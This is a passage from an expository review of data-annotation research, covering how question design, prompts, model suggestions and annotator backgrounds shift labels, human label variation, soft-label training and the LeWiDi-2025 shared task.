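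Model suggestions can help annotators, but they can also sway those who are unsure. Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to re-examine difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with their labels, without telling them which answer came from the model. In about half of the cases, the annotators adopted the model's label or added it to their own. Penquitt and colleagues had annotators label some objects with a proposed class shown and some without. For kitchen objects in COCO, the proposal raised the share of votes for that class by 16.8 percentage points, or 7.2 points after a statistical correction. The proposals had no such effect in KITTI, perhaps because cars and pedestrians are easier to tell apart than kitchen utensils. Volkov and colleagues also showed their annotators optional, anonymised model predictions, and acknowledge that these may have influenced the labels.

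Replacing the annotators with models would not remove the problem. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol check the ImageNet-A sample, counting a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. This check caught one of the 14 wrong labels that the human annotator had found.

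## Experiments that change the question annotators are asked

Relabelling a dataset usually changes several things at once. The ImageNet team had new annotators, guidelines and definitions, so nobody can say how much each altered the labels. Experiments can separate such causes. Researchers give comparable groups of annotators the same items but different versions of the annotation instrument, then compare the labels. If the labels differ by more than chance would explain, the instrument is the likely reason.

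### Judging features and judging rules

Suppose a block of flats bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive. A developer building software to enforce the ban could ask annotators which of these features each dog has, then have a program flag any dog with at least one. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this is equivalent to asking annotators directly whether each dog breaks the rule.

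They wrote four rules with three features each: this pet code, a dress code, a school meal policy and a set of guidelines for an online forum. For each rule they chose 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition. One group never saw the rule and only marked which features were present. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. The participants were crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and nobody did both tasks for the same rule. The team recruited the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, but found that differences in age and gender didn't explain the results.

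For each item, the team compared the share of each group whose answers implied a violation. The average gap was about 10 percentage points for clothing and for comments, and about 20 for meals and for pets. These figures ignore which group's share was higher, and some of the gap is due to chance. Two groups of 20 people answering the same question would still differ by an average of about 13 points on an item that divides people evenly.

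Averaging the differences with their signs kept gives better evidence, because chance differences cancel out. People who judged the rule found fewer violations in all four settings. The difference was less than 8 points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets.

Results for single items varied even more. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals, and on up to 63% of those where people had disagreed about the features. They differed significantly on only 3.5% of the comments, no more than a 5% significance test could produce by chance. The average for comments did shift, but the experiment can't show which comments were responsible.

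People who knew the rule also knew the setting, and "high skin exposure" might mean something different at an office than at a party. So the team told a third group the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, before asking them to mark features. Their answers still implied more violations than the rule-judging group found. For comments, the added context widened the gap, and the share of comments with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%. In smaller checks, asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features first.

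Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the judgements of people who had seen the rule. The classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and flagged too many violations. The loss in accuracy was comparable to the loss from adding 20 to 40% label noise to the training data or discarding 50 to 95% of it.

### Which label is correct?

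The team's main explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether someone has broken a rule, so they may want stronger evidence before they report a violation. Calling a medium-sized dog large is harmless in a description, but the owner could lose a home if that judgment decides whether the dog may stay.

Annotators may also think about what the rule is for. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments about an apartment where shoes are banned to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, and a visitor with filthy bare feet does the opposite. People take both into account, so annotators might excuse a large dog that looks placid.

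Accumulated errors could explain part of the gap. If someone wrongly marks each of three absent features 5% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the program will report a violation in 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of cases. People who judge the rule directly give only one answer that counts. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because they also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often. But they marked the features after giving their verdicts, and someone who had just decided that a dog didn't break the rule would have looked inconsistent if they then marked it as aggressive.

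Balagopalan and colleagues say that if a system is meant to reproduce human judgements, the correct label is arguably the one from people who judged whether the rule was broken. They leave open whether people should establish the facts first, and note that courts don't usually ask juries to report their factual findings before a verdict.

There is also a case for the feature labels. A tenant who gave up a large dog because of the ban could fairly object if annotators excused her neighbour's. A landlord who wants the rule applied literally might prefer to have annotators judge only the dog's size and let the program apply the rule. The choice of labels also affects how the classifiers compare. Those trained on feature labels scored worse on a test whose labels all came from people who had judged the rule. If the test had used feature labels, the classifiers trained on rule judgments would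 probably have looked worse. The experiment shows that neither set of labels can replace the other, so the choice between them has to depend on the intended use.

The newspaper's annotators face the same problem. The question on their page is whether a comment is toxic, but the software will use their answers to hide comments. If they knew this, they might press "toxic" less often.

### One screen or two

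Labels can change even when the question stays the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) use the title term for how data-collection methods affect labels and the models trained on them. They took the idea from survey research, where asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertising gets different results from asking whether it should "allow" it.

The team randomly assigned 917 US crowdworkers to five screen designs. Everyone read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, and each of the 3,000 tweets received three labels under each design.

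| Screen design | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

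The highest rate of hate speech was a quarter above the lowest, although the tweets and definitions were identical. The single screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks, produced the lowest rates of both hate speech and offensive language. Annotators using it could choose either label or both, and some may have stopped after choosing one. Seeing the two options together may also have made people focus on the difference between them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the team regretted not including a version with the options in reverse order.

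Annotators who went through their tweets twice gave more positive answers to whichever question came first. Fatigue could explain this, since the second pass began after up to 50 tweets, but the team did not test for it.

The order of the items can also affect the labels. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) mentions an annotator who noticed that a text seemed less subjective when it followed several very subjective ones. It also cites order effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech. Shuffling the items separately for each annotator stops one sequence from affecting everyone's labels in the same way, but it increases disagreement between annotators.

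Kern and colleagues trained language classifiers on the labels from each design and tested each classifier on the labels from all five. The classifiers did not do best on test labels from their own design, as they should have if they had learned that design's quirks. The designs shared their definitions, so the classifiers may mostly have learned what the five sets of labels had in common.

The design used to collect the test labels still affected the scores. For offensive language, classifiers generally did worse on labels from the design that asked about it in a second pass than on labels from the design that asked about it first. A reader comparing classifiers from different papers could therefore mistake a difference in how the test labels were collected for a difference between models. Kern and colleagues found no clearly best design and suggest using several in the same project.

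What annotators do before they start labelling can also affect their labels. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 60 people discuss their own experience of a topic such as immigration with a chatbot before labelling posts about it, while 44 others labelled posts without the conversation. On a five-point scale of harm, the average rating was 3.12 with the conversation and 2.78 without it. The share of "clearly harmful" ratings was 17.3% with the conversation and 9.5% without it.

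The conversation also reduced agreement, whereas annotator training usually increases it. Munir and colleagues think this suggests that the conversation brought out different readings of the posts rather than simply pushing everyone towards seeing harm. But they accept that the higher ratings could partly reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted. Recruiting people with direct experience of the topic had no detectable effect on the harm ratings, so a team that relies on recruitment alone may not get the perspective it recruited for.

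### Twelve ways to ask a language model

When the annotator is a language model, the prompt is the annotation instrument. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models using 12 task designs. The designs differed in whether they covered offensive language and hate speech separately or together, which category came first, whether a prompt contained one tweet or six, and whether it requested a confidence score. The definitions of the two categories stayed the same. Each combination of tweet, model and design ran three times, which produced 755,999 labels for each category.

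A model's labels agreed closely when it repeated the same task, with a median kappa of 0.91, but the median fell to 0.76 when the design changed. Random variation between runs explains little of this drop, because the comparison between designs used each design's most common label over three runs. Agreement with the majority of the human annotators was lower still, at 0.54.

The share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. Some of this variation came from the models, with GPT-5.4 averaging 18.6% and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%. The designs also mattered, but their effects varied by model. Putting six tweets in a prompt raised the share labelled hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. Asking both questions together, with offensive language first, raised it by 11.7 percentage points for Mistral Large 3 and lowered it by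 5.5 for GPT-4o-mini.

Why doesn't repeating a prompt reveal any of this? Reiter and colleagues treat each estimated rate as a sum:

estimate = overall average + effect of model + effect of design + effect of that model with that design + run-to-run noise

Repeating one prompt changes only the last term, the noise. Averaging a thousand runs would remove that noise but leave the three effects in place, as with the heights from dating profiles.

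Adding these sources of variation one at a time shows how much they widen the 95% margin of error around an estimated rate:

| Variation included | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tweets | ±1.5 points | ±1.7 points |
| Also repeated runs | ±1.6 | ±1.8 |
| Also task design | ±11.1 | ±11.4 |
| Also choice of model | ±12.8 | ±17.7 |

Collecting more tweets would barely help. With an unlimited supply, the margin for hate speech would fall only from 17.7 points to about 17.6.

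Reiter and colleagues also report that design and model together multiply the variance for hate speech by 110.6. That factor depends on the size of the dataset, because it is relative to the sampling error for 3,000 tweets. With 300 tweets and the same effects, it would be about 12. The margins in the last row also treat the seven models as a random sample of the models a researcher might use, so they include uncertainty that someone already committed to GPT-5.4 doesn't face. GPT-5.4's labels were also the most consistent across designs, with an average kappa of 0.84, compared with 0.35 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Stronger models may therefore be less sensitive to design, although seven models are too few to establish this.

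Kern and colleagues had shown with the same tweets that the way questions are presented also affects human annotators, but the effects on people and models differ. The standard deviation of the hate speech rate was 2.7 points across the five screen designs shown to people and 5.1 across the six comparable designs given to models. Asking both questions together lowered the rate of offensive language by 6.0 points for people and raised it by 2.7 for the models. A team that tests its questions on people therefore can't assume that a model will respond the same way.

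Reiter and colleagues conclude that models' own confidence scores can't replace testing several designs to identify unstable labels, partly because the scores also depend on the design. Confidence about offensive language fell by 6.6 points when tweets came in batches, and asking for a score changed some of the labels. But the scores did better in their results than this conclusion suggests. The average gap between stated confidence and agreement with another design was only 5 to 6 points, smaller than the gap for another run of the same design. For GPT-5.4, low confidence also predicted well which tweets would change labels, with an AUC of 0.93. A team can therefore use confidence to find fragile labels, but not to estimate how far the overall rate would move under another design.

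That requires running another design, which is cheap. Labelling all 3,000 tweets once with GPT-5.4 cost about $4 when each tweet had its own prompt, and about $1 when six tweets shared a prompt.

### When the answer should change

Some changes to a prompt should change the labels. A good annotator should label more comments toxic if the newspaper widens its definition of toxicity, but should give the same labels if the newspaper only rewords the definition.

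*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) proposes a way to test how much an LLM's labels depend on the definition it is given. The method replaces the definition of a concept such as protest, keeps the rest of the prompt the same, and compares how many labels change with how many change after a paraphrase that preserves the meaning. The paraphrase is a necessary control, since *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that prompts with the same meaning could produce substantially different labels, particularly in tasks that require interpretation.

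Models can also fail to respond to a real change of definition. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four models to judge the same texts by three separate criteria: offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions for causing harm. A joke full of swear words might meet the first criterion but neither of the others. The models often gave the same answer under the intent and instructions criteria when the answers should have differed. On a sample of Civil Comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91% of the texts with offensive wording but only 25% of those with harmful intent.

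Scoring each criterion on its own can hide such failures. Suppose three texts should get the answers safe/safe, safe/unsafe and unsafe/safe under two criteria. A model that always answers "safe" is right about two of the three texts under each criterion, but gets both answers right for only one. Zhang and colleagues therefore score each pair of answers together.

The answer key is uncertain. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each text on six features, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. On one dataset, these labels matched the original human labels for 86% of texts under the wording criterion, 75% under intent and 70% under instructions. Some disagreement is expected because the original labels didn't separate the criteria, but some of the models' apparent mistakes may be errors in the key.

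### When the text gives no answer

Annotation instruments also determine what annotators can do when an item doesn't contain the answer, a problem Harvey and colleagues called impossibility. Language models complicate this because they may have the answer from another source.

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, wrote short texts about people who shared the names of 995 public figures, and asked three models for each person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender. They told the models to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer "cannot determine". They also made versions of each text with other names, including an unrelated invented one, to test whether the famous name affected the answers.

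When a text contradicted what the models had learned about the famous person, they followed the text, and in the main experiment none of them gave the remembered answer instead. When the text didn't give the information, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered "cannot determine" for occupation, age and country every time. GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes answered from memory. It gave the public figure's real occupation for 17.0% of the famous names, the right age bracket for 14.9% and the right country for 6.8%, and never did so for the invented names. Given only a sentence saying that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden, it answered that she was an entertainer.

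GPT-5.6 Luna produced 359 such unsupported labels for the famous names, and 354 of them (98.6%) were true of the public figure. They were still errors, because the labels were supposed to record information given in the text, but checking them against an encyclopaedia would miss nearly all of these errors. A researcher using the labels to study how often newspapers mention people's occupations would conclude that they mention celebrities' occupations more often than other people's, even if they don't. A label could also be wrong about the person in the text, who might be a different person named Sheryl Crow.

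The wording of the instructions made a large difference. The figure for occupation rose from 17.0% to 25.7% when the prompt warned that experts would check the labels and that inaccurate annotators would be removed. Promising a bonus for every answer other than "cannot determine" raised it to 29.3%. Although the warning reads like a request for care, it could encourage a model to use its memory if the model takes accuracy to mean truth about the world.

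Adding a reminder to the prompt that the person might only share a name with somebody famous reduced the remembered answers to zero, and so did replacing the name with a placeholder. But the reminder made GPT-5.6 Luna too cautious about gender, and its accuracy on texts whose pronouns gave the answer fell from 85.9% to 77.7%. With the placeholder, its accuracy on those texts rose to 100%, though a project that needs to know who a text is about can't hide the names.

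Wang and Song tested only three models, on very short invented texts, and two of them never had the problem for these categories. But all three often guessed gender from the first name despite the instruction.

None of these distinctions would appear in the data without the "cannot determine" option. Annotators would assign an occupation even to texts that don't indicate one, and nobody could tell the supported labels from the guesses. The mushroom dataset lost the same kind of information when its maker merged "of unknown edibility" with "poisonous".

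An extra option also helps when a text supports more than one answer. Suppose ten annotators must choose yes or no, and they split five to five. Five may be sure of yes and five sure of no, or all ten may find both answers reasonable and choose at random. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that forced choices can't distinguish these cases, and recommend adding "maybe" or letting people select every reasonable answer. On toxicity ratings from Civil Comments, the language model that the usual method chose as the best substitute for human raters performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

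However, annotators can overuse an escape option. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to multiple-choice questions that all had an answer. A small language model, SmolLM2-1.7B, chose it for 7.1% of the questions in one science test, with almost no effect on its accuracy. A version with further training chose it for 86.5%, and its accuracy fell by 49 points. So a team that adds the option needs to test it both on items that have an answer and on items that don't.

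### Beyond crowdworkers and tweets

Most of this evidence comes from crowdworkers in North America and from tweets or comments about sensitive subjects, but the basic effect extends further. Three of the four datasets in the experiment on rules and features consisted of photographs, and suggested answers also swayed some of Penquitt and colleagues' annotators. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that choices such as how the prompt was phrased or which model was used could shift labels for business texts by 12 to 85 percentage points.

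The sizes of the effects are less likely to carry over to ordinary datasets, because the researchers chose difficult items. Balagopalan and colleagues picked photographs and comments in which at least one feature was arguably present. Kern and colleagues included tweets on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and Reiter and colleagues reused them. Munir and colleagues wrote posts that people with different backgrounds would read differently. An ordinary dataset contains more clear cases, which annotators should label the same way with any reasonable instrument, so changing the instrument should shift the overall label rates less.

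Survey researchers have long found that wording affects answers about opinions more than answers about facts. Something similar may hold for language models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave each text to models with 64 prompts and found that the labels often varied most for texts that people found hard to classify. The pattern differed between models. Where it holds, a label that changes with the prompt is a warning that the text is ambiguous.

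None of these experiments compared experts with crowdworkers, so it isn't clear whether experts are equally sensitive to changes in the question. Experts may have firmer definitions and less reason to hurry. But the purpose of the question also affected the radiologists who changed the label for an enlarged heart once they were using it to prioritise cases.

Comparisons are safer than absolute rates. If the newspaper wants to know whether toxicity fell after it changed its house rules, it can use the same instrument before and after the change. An instrument that labels too many comments toxic will inflate both figures, but the comparison works only if the instrument makes the same errors in both periods. If the new rules lead people to replace open insults with sarcasm, and annotators who can't see the thread tend to miss sarcasm, the measured rate will fall even if the comments are just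 as hostile.

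## Studies that collect many labels for the same item

Unlike experiments with screens and prompts, which change the question, other studies ask many people the same question. They show what a dataset loses when it keeps only the most common answer.

Suppose the newspaper shows 1,000 comments to a large panel of readers, and every comment splits them 60 to 40. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 100% on the majority labels but agrees with a randomly chosen reader only 60% of the time. If the readers had split 95 to 5, the model would still score 100% but would agree with a random reader 95% of the time. A score on majority labels therefore doesn't show whether the readers mostly agreed about the comments or were closely divided.

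When annotators have more than two options, the winning label may not have a majority. GoEmotions is a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with 28 emotion categories. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski cites the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" One annotator chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, a third admiration, a fourth gratitude, and a fifth approval and desire. The finished dataset keeps an emotion only if at least two people chose it, so the comment's only label is approval, which three of the five annotators did not choose.

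GoEmotions trained a language model on these consensus labels. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed emotions and false ones, was 0.46, but the model still matched the consensus better than 87% of the individual annotators did. Kucharski's explanation is that the model had, at best, learned the rule for combining the votes.

### From noise to variation

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement among annotators often reflects real ambiguity in the items. Dataset makers have traditionally assumed that each item has one right label and that aggregating labels removes the noise around it. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism labels in Arabic dialects, traces the objection to this assumption back to Aroyo and Welty.

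Collecting more labels tests whether dissenting votes are only occasional slips. If they are, one answer should stand out more clearly as the votes accumulate. In 2019 Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had 50 crowdworkers label each of nearly 500 natural language inference items, and the disagreement persisted. ChaosNLI, which Yixin Nie and colleagues published in 2020, collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, report that most of those items stayed disputed, and that models were more accurate where people agreed. Because Nie and colleagues had chosen items whose first few labels conflicted, the result shows that such disagreement persists but doesn't show that most sentences cause it.

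Barbara Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) named the phenomenon "human label variation". Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Her definition includes variation caused by ambiguous items, unsure annotators or questions with several correct answers, but not by inattention.

### The same statement in words and in pictures

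Some disagreement may come from missing information. In the earlier example of the guitarist, a photograph might show whether the hall was empty. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether photographs resolve such disagreements. Five annotators did the same inference task on 225 caption-statement pairs, and later judged each statement against the photograph its caption described.

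Disagreement did not clearly fall. The average entropy of the votes was 0.47 bits for captions and 0.54 for photographs, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.15. This near-zero average hides many changes in both directions:

| Change from caption to photograph | Statements |
|---|---|
| Less disagreement | 63 |
| More disagreement | 85 |
| Same amount of disagreement, different spread of labels | 22 |
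| All five switched together to another label | 27 |
| No change in the votes | 28 |

The team had picked captions originally labelled neutral and balanced them so that earlier labels for the photographs were split evenly among the three answers. An ordinary sample would probably show fewer changes.

The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. For captions, the average was 5.4 when they were unanimous and 4.7 when they split three to two, so many people on both sides of a split were fairly sure. The annotators' written explanations showed differences that vote counts could not. Among the statements where disagreement had changed, the team compared 850 pairs of explanations and found 157 in which the annotator had kept the same label for a different reason.

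Models did much worse on the photographs. InternVL3.5-4B matched the majority label for 91.4% of the captions but only 54.8% of the photographs. The published vote counts imply that an ideal guesser would match a random annotator 84% of the time on captions and 82% on photographs, so human disagreement doesn't explain the drop. Much of it comes from contradictions, where the model matched the majority label for only 15.2% of the photographs. The captions hardly tested the ability to recognize contradictions, because they were chosen for being neutral.

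### Scoring agreed and disputed questions separately

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, propose reporting a model's results separately for questions people agree on and questions they dispute. Annotators answered five questions about each of 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all about a German state election. They largely agreed on whether a post was political and whether it concerned Saxony. They often disagreed on whether it was intolerant, whether it offered sensational entertainment, and whether it offered thought-provoking entertainment.

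The team scored six models against the majority label on the agreed questions and used the Brier score on the disputed ones. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the average of (q − p)², where p is the share of annotators who answered yes and q is the share of the model's five runs that answered yes.

The largest version of Qwen 2.5 VL recognised posts about Saxony far better than the medium-sized one, with F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.40. On intolerance, the medium-sized version did better, with a Brier score of 0.12 against 0.20 (lower is better). Ruiz and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't determine how well a model reflects disagreement. That seems fair, although the largest Qwen was also the best of its family on both entertainment questions.

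The disputed results look worse when compared with a simple baseline. Answering "50%" for every post could never score worse than 0.25, because the annotators' share is never more than 0.5 away. On sensational entertainment, all six models did worse than that, scoring between 0.26 and 0.38. This may be partly due to how the team obtained the probabilities, since a model that leans slightly towards yes can answer yes in all five runs and appear certain.

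### How accurate could an emotion classifier be?

As the 60–40 comments show, disagreement limits how well any model can predict a random annotator's label. For item i, the lowest possible error is

eᵢ = 1 − (share of people who would choose the most popular label)

Averaging this over a dataset gives the lowest error, or equivalently the highest accuracy, that any model could reach on that task.

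Nobody knows the true shares. GoEmotions has about 3.4 annotators per comment. With three annotators and a true split of 60 to 40, the votes will be unanimous 28% of the time and two to one otherwise. The most popular label then gets 76% of the votes on average, so someone who treated the vote shares as the true shares would estimate the minimum error at 24% when it is really 40%. With five annotators the estimate would be 30%. Careless votes raise the estimate, because they look like real disagreement.

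In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) measured how much the estimate of the lowest possible error depends on the estimator. With the emotions merged into seven classes, the estimate was 25.8% when the votes were taken at face value and 39.1% after a standard correction for small samples. A representative classifier had an error of 38.8%, so by the first estimate it had room to improve. The second estimate was too high, since the classifier's error was already slightly below it.

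After also trying an adjustment for careless votes, Inoshita found that the unavoidable share of the classifier's error could be from 38% to 103%. Varying the settings further lowered the bottom figure to about 34%, so the paper claims only that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable. This share also depends on the classifier. It was smaller for GPT-4o-mini, which had an error of 52.6% when given only a few examples.

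A low minimum error for a single emotion can reflect how rarely annotators choose it rather than how much they agree. When each emotion is treated as a yes-or-no question, the minimum error is 0.33% for grief and 21.8% for neutral. Annotators chose grief only about 0.3% of the time, so a model that never answered "grief" would do almost as well as the best possible one. Inoshita nevertheless describes the rare emotions with low minimums as ones people agree on.

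Each of these limits applies only to a particular group of annotators, the categories they used and the information they saw. For example, showing annotators the rest of the Reddit thread might remove some of the disagreement and so change the limit.

### How much the annotators' backgrounds explain

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) examined whether people disagree because they belong to different groups. Among 1,062 candidates, they found eight safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and their countries. For each dataset, they split the ratings into the item's effect, the rater's stable tendency and a remainder, much as Chew and colleagues did for label errors. They then measured how much the variance between raters shrank when the model included either each rater's age, gender and, where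 recorded, ethnicity, or their cultural zone. The zones group countries by how their residents answered the World Values Survey.

| What people rated | Reduction from demographics | Reduction from cultural zone |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (PRISM) | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Toxicity of posts (CREHate) | 5.6% | 0.4% (not significant) |
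| Offensiveness of comments (D3) | 0.8% | 5.2% |

Across all eight datasets, the average reduction was 5.25% for demographics and 5.08% for culture. The average for culture falls to 3.2% without one dataset of generated images, where the reduction was 18.4%. In that dataset, raters from each culture judged different images, which makes the effects of culture and image harder to separate.

Differences this small can be statistically significant and still be of little use for predicting any one person's tendency. If two equally large groups account for 5% of the variance, and tendencies follow a bell curve, a random member of the stricter group will be stricter than a random member of the other about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Roughly 95% of the lasting variation is between people in the same demographic categories.

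Small average differences can still matter for particular items. One comment in D3 attacked the Roman Catholic Church. None of the 8 raters from countries with secular, self-expressive values called it offensive, while all 5 from countries with traditional, self-expressive values did. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four groups of this kind and estimated that in most of the datasets, about 10% of items were probably unsafe according to raters from exactly one group. A team that left out raters from that group would label those items safe.

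Some of that 10% is probably due to chance, because the method accepts groups as small as three raters. If raters overall are evenly split on an item, two groups of three would differ enough to meet the method's criterion about 22% of the time. With a stricter threshold, the share of items that met the criterion fell to about 3%.

Individual annotators differ in more stable ways than their demographics suggest. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), which uses toxicity ratings from 5,002 people, is named after the mistake of inferring one person's views from their group's average. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise which of four annotators had produced a label and its explanation. It was right 57% of the time when given a single annotation and 96% when given the average of fifty, compared with 25% for guessing.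 The explanations also contain writing habits, such as length and the use of "might", so this doesn't prove that the annotators' judgements were equally distinctive. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) notes that nobody has linked variation to demographics in another task, deciding how two passages of text are logically related.

### Training and scoring without a majority vote

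A team that wants a model to learn the spread of votes can train it on soft labels. The usual loss for one item is

loss = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

where pₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k and qₖ is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when the two match. For a 60–40 comment, the model therefore learns to answer 60%, whereas a majority label would push it towards 100%. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) describes the result of majority labels as false confidence on ambiguous items.

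Nearly the same effect can be achieved with software that accepts only hard labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes a method that draws one vote at random for each item on every pass through the data. On average, these draws push the model in the same direction as the soft label would, though each step is noisier.

Another approach predicts each annotator's answer separately. A team can train a model on pairs of text and annotator, or show a language model some of a person's earlier labels. Adding up the predicted answers produces a soft label, and the individual predictions show who would object.

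Testing such models requires a score that uses all the votes. One option is the Manhattan distance, averaged over N items:

D = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ |pᵢₖ − qᵢₖ|

If 60% of annotators call a comment toxic, a model that gives "toxic" a probability of 100% scores |0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0| = 0.8. A model that gives it 40% scores 0.4, which is better because lower scores are better, even though this model rates "not toxic" as more likely and most annotators chose "toxic". The first model is more useful to an editor who has to hide or show the comment according to the majority.

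### Results from the 2025 shared task

In the Learning with Disagreements shared task, teams compete to predict how people will disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. Teams could predict the spread of votes, each annotator's answer or both. The table compares the best result in each task with a baseline that always gives the most common spread or answer. Lower scores are better, and the measures differ between datasets, so only the two figures within a cell are comparable.

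| Dataset | Spread of votes: best / baseline | Individual answers: best / baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 0.746 / 1.170 | 0.156 / 0.239 |
| Irony in nine languages | 0.422 / 0.518 | 0.289 / 0.316 |
| Paraphrase, rated −5 to 5 | 0.983 / 3.231 | 0.080 / 0.362 |
| Natural language inference | 0.233 / 0.595 | 0.124 / 0.345 |

The irony scores are Manhattan distances, which count every error twice when there are two labels. Halving them gives the average error in the predicted share of people who saw irony, which was 21 percentage points for the best system and 26 for the baseline. Only one team predicted individual irony judgements significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect this was because the dataset had 506 annotators.

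The gains were much larger for paraphrase and inference, where the same four people had labelled every item and explained their answers. The leading systems used those explanations. An explanation can reveal its label, so the gain means less if a system had access to the explanations for its test items.

The three best systems overall predicted individual annotators' answers first and derived the spread of answers from them. The winner, Opt-ICL, was a language model given many earlier labels from the annotator it was imitating. These labels greatly improved its results, while demographic information made almost no difference. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) came second with a similar approach, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*. Demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity, did help one team's smaller model, perhaps because it had less information about each person's past labels.

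Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether these systems can predict the labels of annotators they haven't seen. In a related task, Saakyan and colleagues asked four language models, two of them specially trained, to predict how each cultural quadrant would judge an item. On the only dataset with all four quadrants, no model consistently beat a baseline that labeled every item unsafe.

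Keeping all the votes helps most when the items are ambiguous. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compared training on new majority labels with training on the full spread of the same votes. Using the full spread raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points on a set of ambiguous images. The benefit was smaller on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are mostly clear. Majority labels are probably good enough when annotators rarely disagree, or when a team has a lot of data and needs only the most popular answer.

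### How much disagreement is carelessness?

A dataset that keeps every label also keeps labels from people who weren't paying attention. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), eight paid crowdworkers labelled each of several thousand Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it, or neither. Agreement in the first two batches was 0.746 and 0.710, below the 0.80 or so that the researchers had expected. They found that several prolific workers were labelling posts without reading them. After they removed such workers and replaced their labels, agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908.

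The team chose which workers to remove by how rarely they matched the majority of the other seven. Removing workers who often disagree raises agreement even if they were careful, so the higher scores don't prove that all the removed workers were careless. Better evidence of carelessness is that some had answered at random or followed a fixed pattern.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested such filters on two datasets that still contained known spammers. In one, 123 people had rated the safety of chatbot conversations, and other quality checks had marked 19 of these raters as spammers. In the other, 40 of 207 crowdworkers answering a survey about their work were spammers. The filters often removed honest people who disagreed with other annotators. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average ratings moved further from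 those of the honest group.

In these datasets, most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the recognisable spammers tended to give the same answer every time, whereas the filters mostly assume that spammers answer at random. If most of the newspaper's comments are harmless, someone who always presses "not toxic" will usually agree with the majority and may pass the filter, while the annotator who has faced abuse about her accent may agree less often and be removed. *NUTMEG* (2025) tries to avoid this with a statistical model that estimates each annotator's competence but allows whole groups to differ consistently in their answers.

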